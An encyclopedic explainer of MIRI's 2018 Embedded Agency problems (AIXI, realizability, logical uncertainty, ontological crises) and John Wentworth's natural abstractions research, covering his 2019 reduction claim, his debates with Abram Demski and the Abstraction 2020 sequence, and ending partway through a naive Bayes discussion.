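# Natural abstractions research and the problem of embedded world-models, 2018 to 2025

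## The problem of modelling a world larger than the modeller, as stated in 2018

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, and so is smaller than that world. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on physical hardware. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that is separate from its environment, exchanges signals with it through fixed channels, and has room for a full description of every world it might be in. The term "embedded world-models" covers the problems that arise when an embedded agent tries to represent the world that contains it.

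The best-known list of these problems is in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, the survey first appeared on the web in 2018, the paper followed in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version in August 2020.

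In 2019 John Wentworth proposed that problems of this kind reduce to questions about abstraction, which means discarding information about a system while keeping what is needed to answer some class of questions about it. The research that followed is called natural abstractions. By 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell were working mainly on how to translate concepts between minds and read them out of neural networks. Whether that work still addresses the 2018 problem, part of it, or something else depends on what the 2018 problem was.

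### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant explain embedded agents by contrast with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could play the part and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Learning is elimination, as Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it: AIXI drops a program once the program's output disagrees with the history so far. At step k, with m as the last step, it chooses

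$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly the given observations and rewards when a universal computer U runs them on the given actions. The bracketed term is the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums represent choosing the best action at each future step and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

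Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a character playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. This is possible because of an assumed Cartesian boundary, a clean separation between agent and environment with fixed inputs and outputs. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

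*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), an earlier MIRI report, describes a game that shows what the boundary leaves out. A box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a great deal of computation. The box also has a thermometer, and destroys its contents if the agent gives off too much heat. The right move depends on how hot the agent's own thinking makes it. No environment in AIXI's framework can represent this, because such an environment receives only the agent's actions, so thinking has no side effects on it.

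Hutter acknowledged from the outset that AIXI's major drawback is that no computer can run it. Demski and Garrabrant are less concerned with this practical difficulty than with the theoretical limitation behind it. AIXI is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable, so the theory defines good reasoning only for an agent far more powerful than anything it has to reason about.

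"Embedded Agency" draws four groups of problems from Emmy's situation: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (how to build or become a more capable successor that keeps one's goals) and subsystem alignment (how to stop the parts of an agent from working against the whole). It lists seven topics under embedded world-models: realizability, logical uncertainty, high-level models, multi-level models, ontological crises, naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning.

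### Realizability, and what survives without it

Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers and has a nonzero prior probability. The agent starts with many possible worlds and uses evidence to narrow them down to the right one. Emmy can't start this way if she has no room for even one exact model of her world.

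Considering fewer hypotheses does not solve the problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between observations. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains it must also take more than t steps. None of its hypotheses describes such a world, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

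An agent that predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses still has a limit on how much worse it can predict than any hypothesis in the mixture. If hypothesis h has prior weight π(h), the mixture gives any sequence of evidence e a probability of at least π(h) × h(e), because h alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds h's by at most −log₂ π(h) bits, where one bit is the penalty for giving the actual outcome half as much probability. A hypothesis with prior 1/1024 can therefore outpredict the mixture by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. If that hypothesis predicts a thousand binary observations perfectly, the mixture loses at most 10 bits over all of them, while blind guessing would lose 1,000.

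This argument holds even if no hypothesis is true, which is why Demski and Garrabrant resist the common description of AIXI as assuming a computable world. AIXI's predictions come within a fixed distance of any computable predictor's, whatever the world is like.

But predicting well relative to one's own hypotheses doesn't guarantee much. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second, and each tail halves them. Over enough tosses the agent becomes almost certain of one, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. If it starts with even priors, its predictions never fall more than one bit in total behind those of the better hypothesis. Yet both hypotheses are wrong, and when the agent is most confident it expects heads about a third or two-thirds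 of the time, although the coin lands heads half the time.

This small case contains most of what Demski and Garrabrant say can go wrong without realizability. The agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily far off. It may fail to identify what causes what. It may also badly estimate latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly, as the agent here infers the coin's bias. Bad estimates of latent variables are especially awkward for an agent with goals, because much of what one might want, such as a patient's health, has to be inferred from symptoms and readings.

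AIXI's actions have weaker guarantees than its predictions. The optimality results for its behaviour that Demski and Garrabrant cite all assume realizability. One holds if the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's own prior, but this result comes close to restating the definition of AIXI. Another covers a modified AIXI that acts partly at random, and it still requires the true environment to be a program of the kind the agent considers.

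Some researchers have tried to drop the assumption. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a first working agent that keeps a set of deliberately imprecise hypotheses and picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with uncertainty that is hard to express as probabilities. The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than a world larger than the agent.

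### Self-reference

Size is one obstacle to an accurate model. Another is that the model is part of the world it describes and can change that world. Suppose someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the construction crew will see the map and deliberately build something different from what it shows. A bigger sheet of paper won't help, because each map the mapmaker might draw leads to a different road.

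Demski added self-reference to *Embedded World-Models*, the illustrated web version of this part of the survey, shortly after the first posting. It is a harder form of the realizability problem, not a separate entry among the seven. In ordinary machine learning, one can assume realizability without contradiction, even if it is false. When agents predict one another, the assumption itself may be inconsistent. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who both want to win and both predict the other better than chance are in the mapmaker's position.

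Game theory avoids this problem by having each player choose each move at random a third of the time, so that neither can gain by doing anything else. But this assumes the players already know what the world is like and doesn't explain how they might learn it. The "grain of truth" problem is to find a reasonable prior under which players give each other's actual behaviour some positive probability. If each player simply simulates the other, the simulations form an infinite loop. The most general solution Demski and Garrabrant knew of uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. When a definite answer would produce a paradox, the oracle answers at random.

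Formal progress is clearest in this branch of the 2018 list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, proved that for any finite set of output symbols there is a reflective oracle that a computer can approximate, with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, then defined agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a whole universe containing the agent, and the paper shows that the true universe, agent included, is among them. But these ideal agents still have unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant had made the same complaint about reflective oracles in general, objecting that the agents know every consequence of their beliefs.

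### Logical uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent can, in one sense, hold the right model of a large world. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might fit in a notebook, but the notebook's owner still could not work out tomorrow's weather from them. A reader of the full web text of *Embedded Agency* made a similar objection to their remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head, pointing out that many fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Another reader replied that this requires infinite detail, and real computers have finite memory.

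Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply, so it does not cover an agent that has yet to work out some of those implications. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about such implications, and a theory of it would have to combine logic with probability. This is difficult because, by an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could start with a computable but inconsistent assignment and correct it by updating on each new theorem. But such a prior contains no correct hypothesis, so the agent's beliefs would swing back and forth as proofs came in.

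The problem affects empirical reasoning as well as mathematics. An agent that can't compute the consequences of a physical theory doesn't know what the theory predicted, so it can't tell how much credit to give the theory when the data arrive. Logical induction, a partial answer that Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016, relaxes the usual standard of rationality. Instead of being immune to every set of bets that guarantees a loss, a logical inductor has to resist only betting strategies that someone could compute quickly.

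Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the MIRI agenda that the 2018 survey largely reworks, has separate headings for logical uncertainty and realistic world-models. It makes sense to combine them, as an exchange about the web version illustrates. A reader asked why an agent couldn't use a low-resolution simulation of itself, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. The reply was that the agent would then be reasoning approximately about its own computations, which is a problem of logical uncertainty.

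### Models made of tables and chairs

An agent that can't track every particle has to think in larger units. Demski and Garrabrant call models that do this high-level models, and give tables and chairs as examples of what they contain. They want a formal account that would increase people's trust in a system, so the models should also consist of parts that people can understand.

Multi-level modelling is the question of how a crude model relates to more detailed ones. An engineer may usually treat a beam as a rigid bar, but treat it as a lattice of atoms when it cracks. The engineer needs a way to decide when to switch, and how to carry a conclusion from one description to the other. Standard probability theory is little help here. It is as though the agent had several separate networks of variables, of varying accuracy, and usually had the resources to run only the crude ones. The levels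 don't match exactly and may contradict each other. A contradiction can be harmless, because the crude model is known to be approximate, or it can mean that one of the models is wrong.

The problem becomes more serious when the agent has goals. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An ontological crisis, which Peter de Blanc examined in 2011, occurs when an agent's improved model no longer contains the objects its goals refer to. Soares gives an example that looks as easy as possible, in which the goal is to make diamond and the score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's best model of the world is some program that fits its observations, and scoring it requires identifying which parts of the program correspond to atoms. If the program is based on quantum mechanics, it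 should still contain something that corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

Human goals are much harder to define than diamond. Demski and Garrabrant write that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. Fundamental physics has no term for a friendship or a home, and on a strictly reductionist view such things are "less real" than quarks. Demski and Garrabrant find this hopeful, because people who never defined their values at the bottom level can keep them when that level changes. People still wanted warm houses after physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with quantum mechanics. An agent could do the same if it could find houses and warmth again in each new model, but that requires a translation between levels that probability theory does not supply. In a footnote, they raise but do not answer the question of what should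 happen to values when the high level itself changes radically.

One reader found it strange to class ontological crises as a problem of embedded world-models, since a Cartesian agent could face them too. This objection seems right, because if AIXI's goal were to make diamond rather than to maximize its reward signal, it would have to identify the atoms in its programs even though it would still be separate from its environment. AIXI avoids the crisis only because it receives its reward directly through its input channel. Being small does not cause the problem, but it makes the problem harder to escape, because a small agent must state its goals in a coarse vocabulary and should expect to revise that vocabulary.

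### Finding oneself in the model

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself. AIXI models its environment as having a slot for the agent. A physical universe has no such slot, because the agent is part of the matter it is modelling. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that separately keeps what it knows about itself from introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They are not sure this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning.

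Soares had asked what it would take just to state the problem as precisely as Ray Solomonoff stated the problem of predicting a sequence from outside. A precise statement would need the set of worlds that could contain a given algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. It would also need a way to score the agent's success when the world can alter the agent's internals and the boundary between agent and world can move. Finally, it would need a distribution over these worlds that favours simple ones, though they might follow physics no one has thought of yet.

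The obvious shortcut is to remove the boundary inside AIXI and treat its actions and observations as one sequence from a single source. This is commonly believed to fail, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that it does in at least one setting in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their very simple environment, the agent's last action is returned to it as a reward of 0 or 1, yet for some sequences of actions the modified agent never reliably learns this rule. The result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence on its own. A technical adjustment to the probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments.

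Anthropic reasoning, the last item, concerns how to reason when several copies of oneself may exist. A world much larger than the agent has room for such copies. If a model contains two copies of Emmy with identical experiences, she could have a perfect description of that world and still not know which one she is, or whether a world with more copies of her should count as more probable. The survey does little more than mention the problem.

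### What would count as an answer

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world that is as well founded as Bayesian theory is for agents outside it, even if nobody can run it. They side with the theorist who defends an abstract model against a programmer's objection that it is useless in practice, on the grounds that the point is to understand something that also applies to programs one would run. They call the work closer to science than to engineering, and they decline to link problems such as poor world-modelling directly to particular failures of future AI systems. They hope that better basic concepts will help developers understand what they build.

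A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* doubted that such a theory is possible. The commenter argued that theories of ideal reasoning usually take a set of feasible strategies and recommend searching all of them for the best, but that search is not itself feasible. Any agent that can be built is a single member of the set, so these theories describe only the advantage of doing what no real agent can do. Another reader pointed to chess, where perfect play requires searching every line to the end, but searching a few moves ahead with a rough evaluation works well. The first commenter replied that many different procedures approach perfect play in the limit, and that the ideal does not explain why one of them works when cut short and another doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this in the survey, where they say that embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from AIXI's and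 need more than approximations to it.

Later research can use the terms in this list while studying a different problem. Four questions help to tell whether it continues one of the listed problems or replaces it with another.

1. Does it ask the same question? How an agent could learn a model that includes itself is one question. What such a model would look like, if someone simply handed it over, is another.
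2. Does it keep the same assumptions about the agent? A result for an agent with unlimited computing power, or with fixed inputs and outputs, leaves out part of what made Emmy's case hard.
3. Does it count the same thing as success? A technique that works reliably on particular machines may be worth more than a theory of embedded belief, but it is a different achievement.
4. If it achieved everything it aimed for, which of the seven items would it solve?

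## The 2019 claim that embedded agency reduces to abstraction

In August 2019 John Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction", and that solving abstraction would probably solve the rest along the way. He explained why in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which he presented as his intuition rather than a proof.

One of Wentworth's examples of abstraction is a gas. Someone who knows a few summary statistics, such as the average energy and the number of particles, can predict the gas's pressure very precisely without following any single particle. Hearing that a friend is off to play tennis lets someone make some good guesses about the next hour, even though it reveals almost nothing about where the friend's atoms will be. Outside mathematics and programming, most abstractions are fuzzy. For example, a chip designer treats both 0.01 and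 0.02 volts as a logical zero, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. Statistical mechanics was the only field Wentworth knew of that measured abstraction without requiring sharp boundaries.

### From a small map to six problems

Wentworth calls an agent's model a map and the world it describes the territory. His argument starts from the size problem in the 2018 list. An embedded agent can't store the full state of its world, just as a paper street map of New York can't show the position of every atom in the streets, so the agent's map has to leave things out. (A small map might perfectly describe a very symmetrical territory, but Wentworth doubts that many real systems are like this.) An incomplete map is worth making only if it can still be used to answer some questions reliably. Making such a map is abstraction, so a theory of embedded world-models needs a theory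 of which questions a reduced map can be used to answer.

This much is hard to dispute, but it shows only that embedded agents need abstraction. Wentworth's larger claim is that a theory of abstraction would supply most of what a theory of embedded agents lacks. He lists six problems that such a theory should solve first, and names grain of truth, high-level and multi-level models, and ontological crises as 2018 topics that they address. He does not say which problem goes with which topic, but the street map suggests these pairings:

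| Problem | On a street map | Related 2018 topic |
|---|---|---|
| Given a map-making process, say which questions its maps answer reliably | Watch a cartographer at work and conclude that the map will give distances but not potholes | Realizability |
| Given how map and territory correspond, translate questions from one to the other | Turn "How far is Times Square from the Met?" into the distance between two symbols and a scale | Ontological crises |
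| Given a territory, find classes of questions that a much smaller map could answer | Notice that questions about distance and about getting from place to place all depend on the street layout | High-level models |
| Given a territory and a class of questions, make a map that leaves out as much as possible | Omit street widths, building fronts and power lines if people will ask only about routes | High-level models |
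| Given a map and the questions it answers, describe every territory it might represent | Include any city with this layout, whatever lies under its pavements | Realizability, grain of truth |
| Given several maps for different questions, use them together consistently | Combine a street map with a map of the water mains to decide where to dig | Multi-level models |

The fifth problem shows how this approach could help with realizability. An agent too small to describe one exact world may still have room for a map that represents a vast class of worlds, which can include the true one. The agent then has to know which questions it can answer correctly from its map, but it no longer needs a hypothesis that is right about everything.

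The fit with ontological crises is looser. Wentworth's translation problem starts with a known correspondence between map and territory. In Soares's diamond example, the agent has a new model and doesn't know which parts of it correspond to atoms, so finding the correspondence is the hard part. The third and fourth problems also start from a given territory, which someone outside the system could inspect but an embedded agent could not. Wentworth recognises this difficulty but discusses it only later in the post, when he turns to agents that examine their own map-making.

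The six problems do not include logical uncertainty. Wentworth developed the definition of abstraction further in *What is Abstraction?* (December 2019), where a reader asked whether an encrypted summary would still count as an abstraction if its key were extremely hard to find. Wentworth answered that he had generally ignored limits on computation. He expected that a computationally limited version of probability theory, such as logical induction, could replace the ordinary one with similar results. Another reader had pointed out under the August post that, in research on games with hidden information, finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game often takes at least as much computation as solving the whole game. The small map might therefore exist but take too much computation for an agent as limited as Emmy to find.

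### Maps that change the territory

The six problems leave out maps that affect the territory they describe, which Wentworth considers the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. For example, a mischievous official in the transport department could check Google's traffic map and close whichever roads it shows as clear. Drivers can also make the map wrong without malice, because if they all follow the same recommendation to a quiet road, they will fill it with traffic.

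He suggested that such a map should randomize. Google could recommend different routes to different drivers until no change in the mixture would make its predictions more accurate. This is a Nash equilibrium, like the solution to rock-paper-scissors. But a game needs payoffs, and it is unclear what the map's payoff should be. Wentworth expected the theory of ordinary maps to settle this, because knowing what makes a map good when nobody reacts to it would give researchers a natural objective for a map that people do react to. He also expected the simpler theory to describe map-making processes in general, which a map of a world containing map-makers would need to represent. For these reasons he thought abstraction was the key to embedded agency, rather than the reverse.

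Wentworth called self-improving agents the same problem "on hard mode". Such an agent has to model the whole process that produces its maps and work out what would happen if it changed that process. It also has to carry its goals over from the old map to the new one, without an outside view from which to check that either map is right. He therefore proposed that researchers first build a theory of abstraction that covers maps containing themselves, and only then ask how an agent could safely change the way it makes maps. Some kinds of self-improvement, such as rewriting one's code to run faster, don't inherently involve abstraction, and he guessed that these were mostly easier.

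### What decisions and subsystems require

Wentworth also used the other parts of the 2018 survey to decide what kind of theory he needed. An agent that chooses actions by their expected results has to consider what would happen if it took actions it won't take. For example, it must be able to predict what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even if it can read its own program and see that it won't drop the apple. The agent works out its expectations from its map, so the map has to support these counterfactuals.

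Wentworth concluded that both map and territory should be causal models. A causal model is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and it can be used to predict what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. Counterfactuals on the map should match counterfactuals in the territory, or plans that work on the map will fail in the territory. The agent also has to know which variables on the map represent its own computations and actions. This requirement is weaker than a Cartesian boundary because the agent only needs to mark the parts of the world that its choices will change. Wentworth left open how the agent should treat copies of itself, which he considered a later question for decision theory.

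Wentworth noted the next day in *Cartographic Processes* that the process that produces a street map is always a causal model, even though the map itself is not. Accurate maps don't appear by themselves, and nobody can make a street map by sitting in an apartment with the blinds drawn. He wanted causal models partly so that he could eventually make maps of map-making. When a reader asked whether a video camera counts as a map-maker, he replied that the map-making process includes everything on the path from territory to answer: the light source, the objects that reflect the light, the camera and whatever interprets the recording.

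Subsystem alignment is the problem of parts of an agent working against the whole. Wentworth argued that a theory of it has to describe those parts, including any that have maps and goals of their own. The processes of making maps and reflecting on them must therefore be ordinary causal processes too, and the theory "needs to be computable". This rules out appeals to oracles, and therefore the most general solution to the grain-of-truth problem that Demski and Garrabrant knew of. The theory also requires an algorithm that can find map-makers in a territory. Wentworth thought alignment would need such an algorithm anyway, since people will want to point an AI at the humans in the world and tell it to work out what they value.

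### Whether self-reference can wait

Abram Demski replied in the comments that someone might find the right notion of abstraction by studying only maps that don't refer to themselves. But he warned that this setting allows many tempting simplifications, and that looking at self-reference early would help to rule them out.

Wentworth expected the standard for ordinary maps to carry over to the harder theory. One of Demski's worries was that it would not carry over unchanged, because part of a map's value comes from its effects on the territory. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can be perfectly accurate because it causes the run, so a map-maker who cares only about accuracy may cause the disaster that the map predicts. Wentworth's reduction depends most on this step, because without that standard the theory of ordinary maps doesn't show how to build the harder theory.

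Demski was especially worried that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Without self-reference, statements can be treated as true or false, apart from some vagueness. The paradoxes of self-reference may call for a logic with quite different truth values. Reflective oracles avoid paradox by using probabilities, but Demski suspected that this conflates uncertainty about a fact with cases where an agent must treat something as random because it depends on the agent's own belief in a way that would contradict any definite answer. If these are fundamentally different, the right account of abstraction might change.

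Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to raise, and that the answer might involve more than a match between map and territory. He was more confident that beliefs would still look like probabilities. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability covering both ordinary uncertainty and the randomness in game theory, and that throwing away information was the key to finding one.

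### Forgetting the sum of two dice

His example was a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and then has to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible. Afterwards, they must assign each sum the same probability as before the roll.

No fixed rule can do this and still remember anything. A sum of 2 can come only from the roll (1, 1), so a fixed rule always produces the same memory state for that sum. If any other roll led to a different state, that state would reveal that the sum wasn't 2. Every roll must therefore lead to the same state, so the memory contains no information about the roll.

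A commenter found a solution that uses randomness. Suppose the dice show (3, 5). For each possible sum other than 8, pick at random one of the rolls that give that sum. Put the real roll in the list as the entry for 8, and forget which entry was real. The memory might then look like this:

| Sum | Roll in memory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1/36 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2/36 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 3/36 |
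| 5 | (4, 1) | 4/36 |
| 6 | (4, 2) | 5/36 |
| 7 | (2, 5) | 6/36 |
| 8 | (3, 5) | 5/36 |
| 9 | (4, 5) | 4/36 |
| 10 | (6, 4) | 3/36 |
| 11 | (6, 5) | 2/36 |
| 12 | (6, 6) | 1/36 |

Each probability is the ordinary chance of that sum, so the memory contains no information about which sum came up. We can check this by counting the possible lists. One roll gives a sum of 2, two give a sum of 3, and so on up to six for a sum of 7, then back down to one for a sum of 12. Multiplying these numbers gives 86,400 lists. Each list has probability 1/86,400, whatever the true sum.

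The memory still narrows the roll from 36 equally likely results to 11. If someone later reveals that the sum was 8, the list shows that the roll was (3, 5) and not (2, 6) or (4, 4). A roll of two dice carries log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits of information, and the sum accounts for about 3.27 of these. The memory keeps the other 1.90 bits, which is the most any method could keep.

Wentworth found this suggestive because a requirement about information produces the randomness, without any opponent or payoff. In *How to Throw Away Information* he speculated about a game in which one player runs a copy of the other's program and plays whatever beats it. If the original player threw away whatever its own action reveals about the copy's action, it would have to randomize, which might provide a way to derive Nash equilibria. He left the derivation as an open problem and doubted that this rule for throwing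 away information was quite right in general.

The dice are also an easy case, because the roll fixes the sum. A commenter considered two independent coins instead, where the task is to remember the first result and forget the second. Storing the first result keeps one full bit. The general version of the list method stores one entry for each possible result of the second coin, but the two entries disagree about the first coin half the time, so the method keeps only half a bit on average. For other combinations, readers showed that no method reaches the theoretical limit. The example shows that forgetting can require randomness, but it is far from a theory of beliefs that refer to themselves.

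### One decision, or learning over time

In the discussion, Wentworth then pictured the universe as a giant circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it with a box around it. Information goes into the box, the piece calculates for a while, and one decision comes out that serves some goal. Demski said to imagine an agent more as a flow through a fluid.

His technical reason was that, by almost any standard, an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs can't expect to get any single decision right. The most one can ask is that it keeps improving. In logical induction, for example, beliefs may break the rules of probability at any given moment but approach them over time. On this view, a theory of rational but limited agents has to be about how they change. Demski added that an agent-like structure is unlikely to exist unless some learning process produced it. He also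 argued that robust delegation, the problem of handing one's goals on to a more capable successor, is central and can't wait for a later stage. He regarded existential risk from AI as a failure of robust delegation more than of world-modelling or decision theory.

Wentworth conceded much of this. He accepted that the field would eventually need a theory of agents that learn over time, and said Demski had largely convinced him that robust delegation mattered. But he disputed the order of work. He did not expect anyone to make significant progress on agents that learn before there was a theory of "one-shot" agents, which take in some data, calculate and act. He argued that people can study an agent without understanding the process that produced it, and gave the example of cats. People knew that cats pursue goals, and had worked out some of what they want, long before anyone knew about evolution.

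Demski thought this overstated the case. He pointed out that cats learn too, and that Wentworth himself had compared the behaviour of a single-celled organism to gradient descent, a method of improving step by step. He also argued that the static picture had received more attention because it was easier to analyse, so the easy discoveries were more likely to lie elsewhere. But he conceded that theories of learning often describe only what happens in the very long run, and that he had sometimes called them the easy version of the problem and one-shot rationality under real limits the hard version. He did not think Wentworth's choice was a mistake and encouraged him to continue if he was making progress.

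The cat example shows that people can recognise an agent and find out what it wants without knowing how it came to exist. This supports Wentworth's order of work only for that purpose, and doesn't answer Demski's question of how a limited reasoner ought to form beliefs.

### Ideal agents and existing agents

Wentworth soon came to a similar diagnosis. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, published by the end of September 2019, traced many of his disagreements with Demski to different goals. Designing an artificial agent requires finding one design with very strong properties, even if most real agents lack them, while describing existing agents requires results that hold for all of them, even if those results are weaker. Logical induction was a major advance for designers, but bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors. Wentworth thought most MIRI researchers were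 trying to design agents, whereas he had come to embedded agency because he wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets as agents.

Of the topics in the 2018 survey, Wentworth considered robust delegation mainly a design problem, but he thought the lack of a Cartesian boundary and most of the problems of embedded world-models were central to both design and description. A reader who also worked on description thought the two goals were further apart, because describing humans means modelling the whole world in terms of the environment they perceive, at the right level of detail for each context. A later post, *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, treats the two as increasingly separate bodies of work and sums up the 2018 work as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI".

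In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth still treated ideal agents as a limiting case that real agents approach, and said that one learns what the ideal is like by looking at real agents. His example was financial markets. According to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system that nobody can exploit for a sure profit behaves as though it maximizes the expected value of some fixed measure of utility. Markets are very hard to exploit, but in general they have no such measure. If a market's traders together go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each, the market may then be willing to swap the two stocks one for one, or only two for one, depending on which traders grew rich along the way. Observing markets thus exposed an unstated assumption in the theorems, that history doesn't matter. This is a good reason to expect describing real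 systems to help with the 2018 problems, although it is a different activity from the one Demski and Garrabrant had proposed.

### Abstraction 2020

In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a charitable fund that supports work on long-term risks, gave Wentworth $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency using real-world systems. This led to *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of 26 posts. Its stated purpose was "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency", so solving the 2018 problems was still the declared goal.

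The opening post, *What is Abstraction?*, turns the August idea into a rough definition. The definition starts with a detailed "concrete" model and a set of queries, which are statements about the system whose probabilities one might want. The smallest adequate abstract model keeps exactly the information that affects those probabilities. For a street map, a query might be whether the Met is less than a mile from the Hudson.

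Wentworth immediately saw that this makes anything an abstraction of anything if one may choose the queries freely, because one can pick whatever the map happens to contain information about. He answered that some large sets of queries all depend on roughly the same small amount of information. For example, almost any question about the later large-scale behaviour of a gas depends on the same few quantities. He called such cases natural abstractions, and held that they are a property of the territory, not of the person asking. One reader objected that useful summaries depend on goals, and imagined two friends who care only whether a scrambled numerical code computed from a DNA sequence is prime. The reply was that some people might want that fact, but that writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a far wider range of goals.

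For agents that make decisions, the queries also have to include counterfactuals. *Causal Abstraction Toy Model* works through a small case. A medical sensor measures a constant quantity X several times, with independent errors, to get readings M₁ to Mₙ. It averages them and displays an estimate Y, which contains a little extra error from starting and stopping the device. The concrete model is

$$P[X,M_1,\ldots,M_n,Y]=P[X]\left(\prod_i P[M_i\mid X]\right)P\left[Y\,\Big|\,\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i\right]$$

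The obvious abstraction replaces all the readings with their average, M. This works for counterfactuals because setting X or Y by hand has the same effects in both models, and setting M corresponds to setting all the readings at once to values with that average, though many sets of readings have the same average.

The average is less reliable for inferring X from the readings. It contains all their information about Y, but it can omit some of their information about X. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 1 unit in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Three readings of 10 show only that X lies between 9 and 11. Readings of 9.1, 10 and 10.9 have the same average, but they show that X lies between 9.9 and 10.1.

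Wentworth's remedy is to keep in M all the information the readings carry about either neighbour, which in this example means adding the smallest and largest readings. The abstract model then answers every probability question about X, M and Y correctly. It also keeps working as part of a larger model, because the readings carry information about the rest of the world only through X and Y. One can therefore simplify part of a model by looking only at its immediate surroundings, which is what an agent with limited memory would need. But the example starts with the full concrete model and its variables, and it does not address how an agent could find such an abstraction without first having that model.

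When Wentworth restated the definitions in *Public Static* in June 2020, he chose the queries more specifically, by keeping only the information that matters far away. For example, the exact voltages inside a calculator have no effect a short distance from the circuit, but the answer on its display can affect anyone who reads it.

### Looking for a world-model in a bacterium

Wentworth came to these ideas through a problem in biology. In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, he observed that biologists describe a bacterium as taking in information and making decisions, though their detailed models contain only chemistry. He asked how one would calculate the bacterium's model of the world and its goals from a complete description of that chemistry.

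He was thinking of *E. coli*, which finds food by chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals. As Wentworth explained on AXRP, the cell is so small that its measurements of sugar are extremely noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if the concentration is falling. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube.

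To look for a world-model in such a system, Wentworth began with one of the simplest kinds, called naive Bayes. It has one hidden fact and several observations, which are independent of one another once the fact is known. He illustrated it with a seismologist who knows no statistics but gives each earthquake sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it stays silent, and then adds up the scores. Under naive Bayes, the evidence from each sensor adds up in the same way, so the seismologist is using such a model without knowing it. In general, a system that computes f(x) from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on contains a naive Bayes model if there are functions G and gᵢ and a constant c for which

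$$G(f(x)) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

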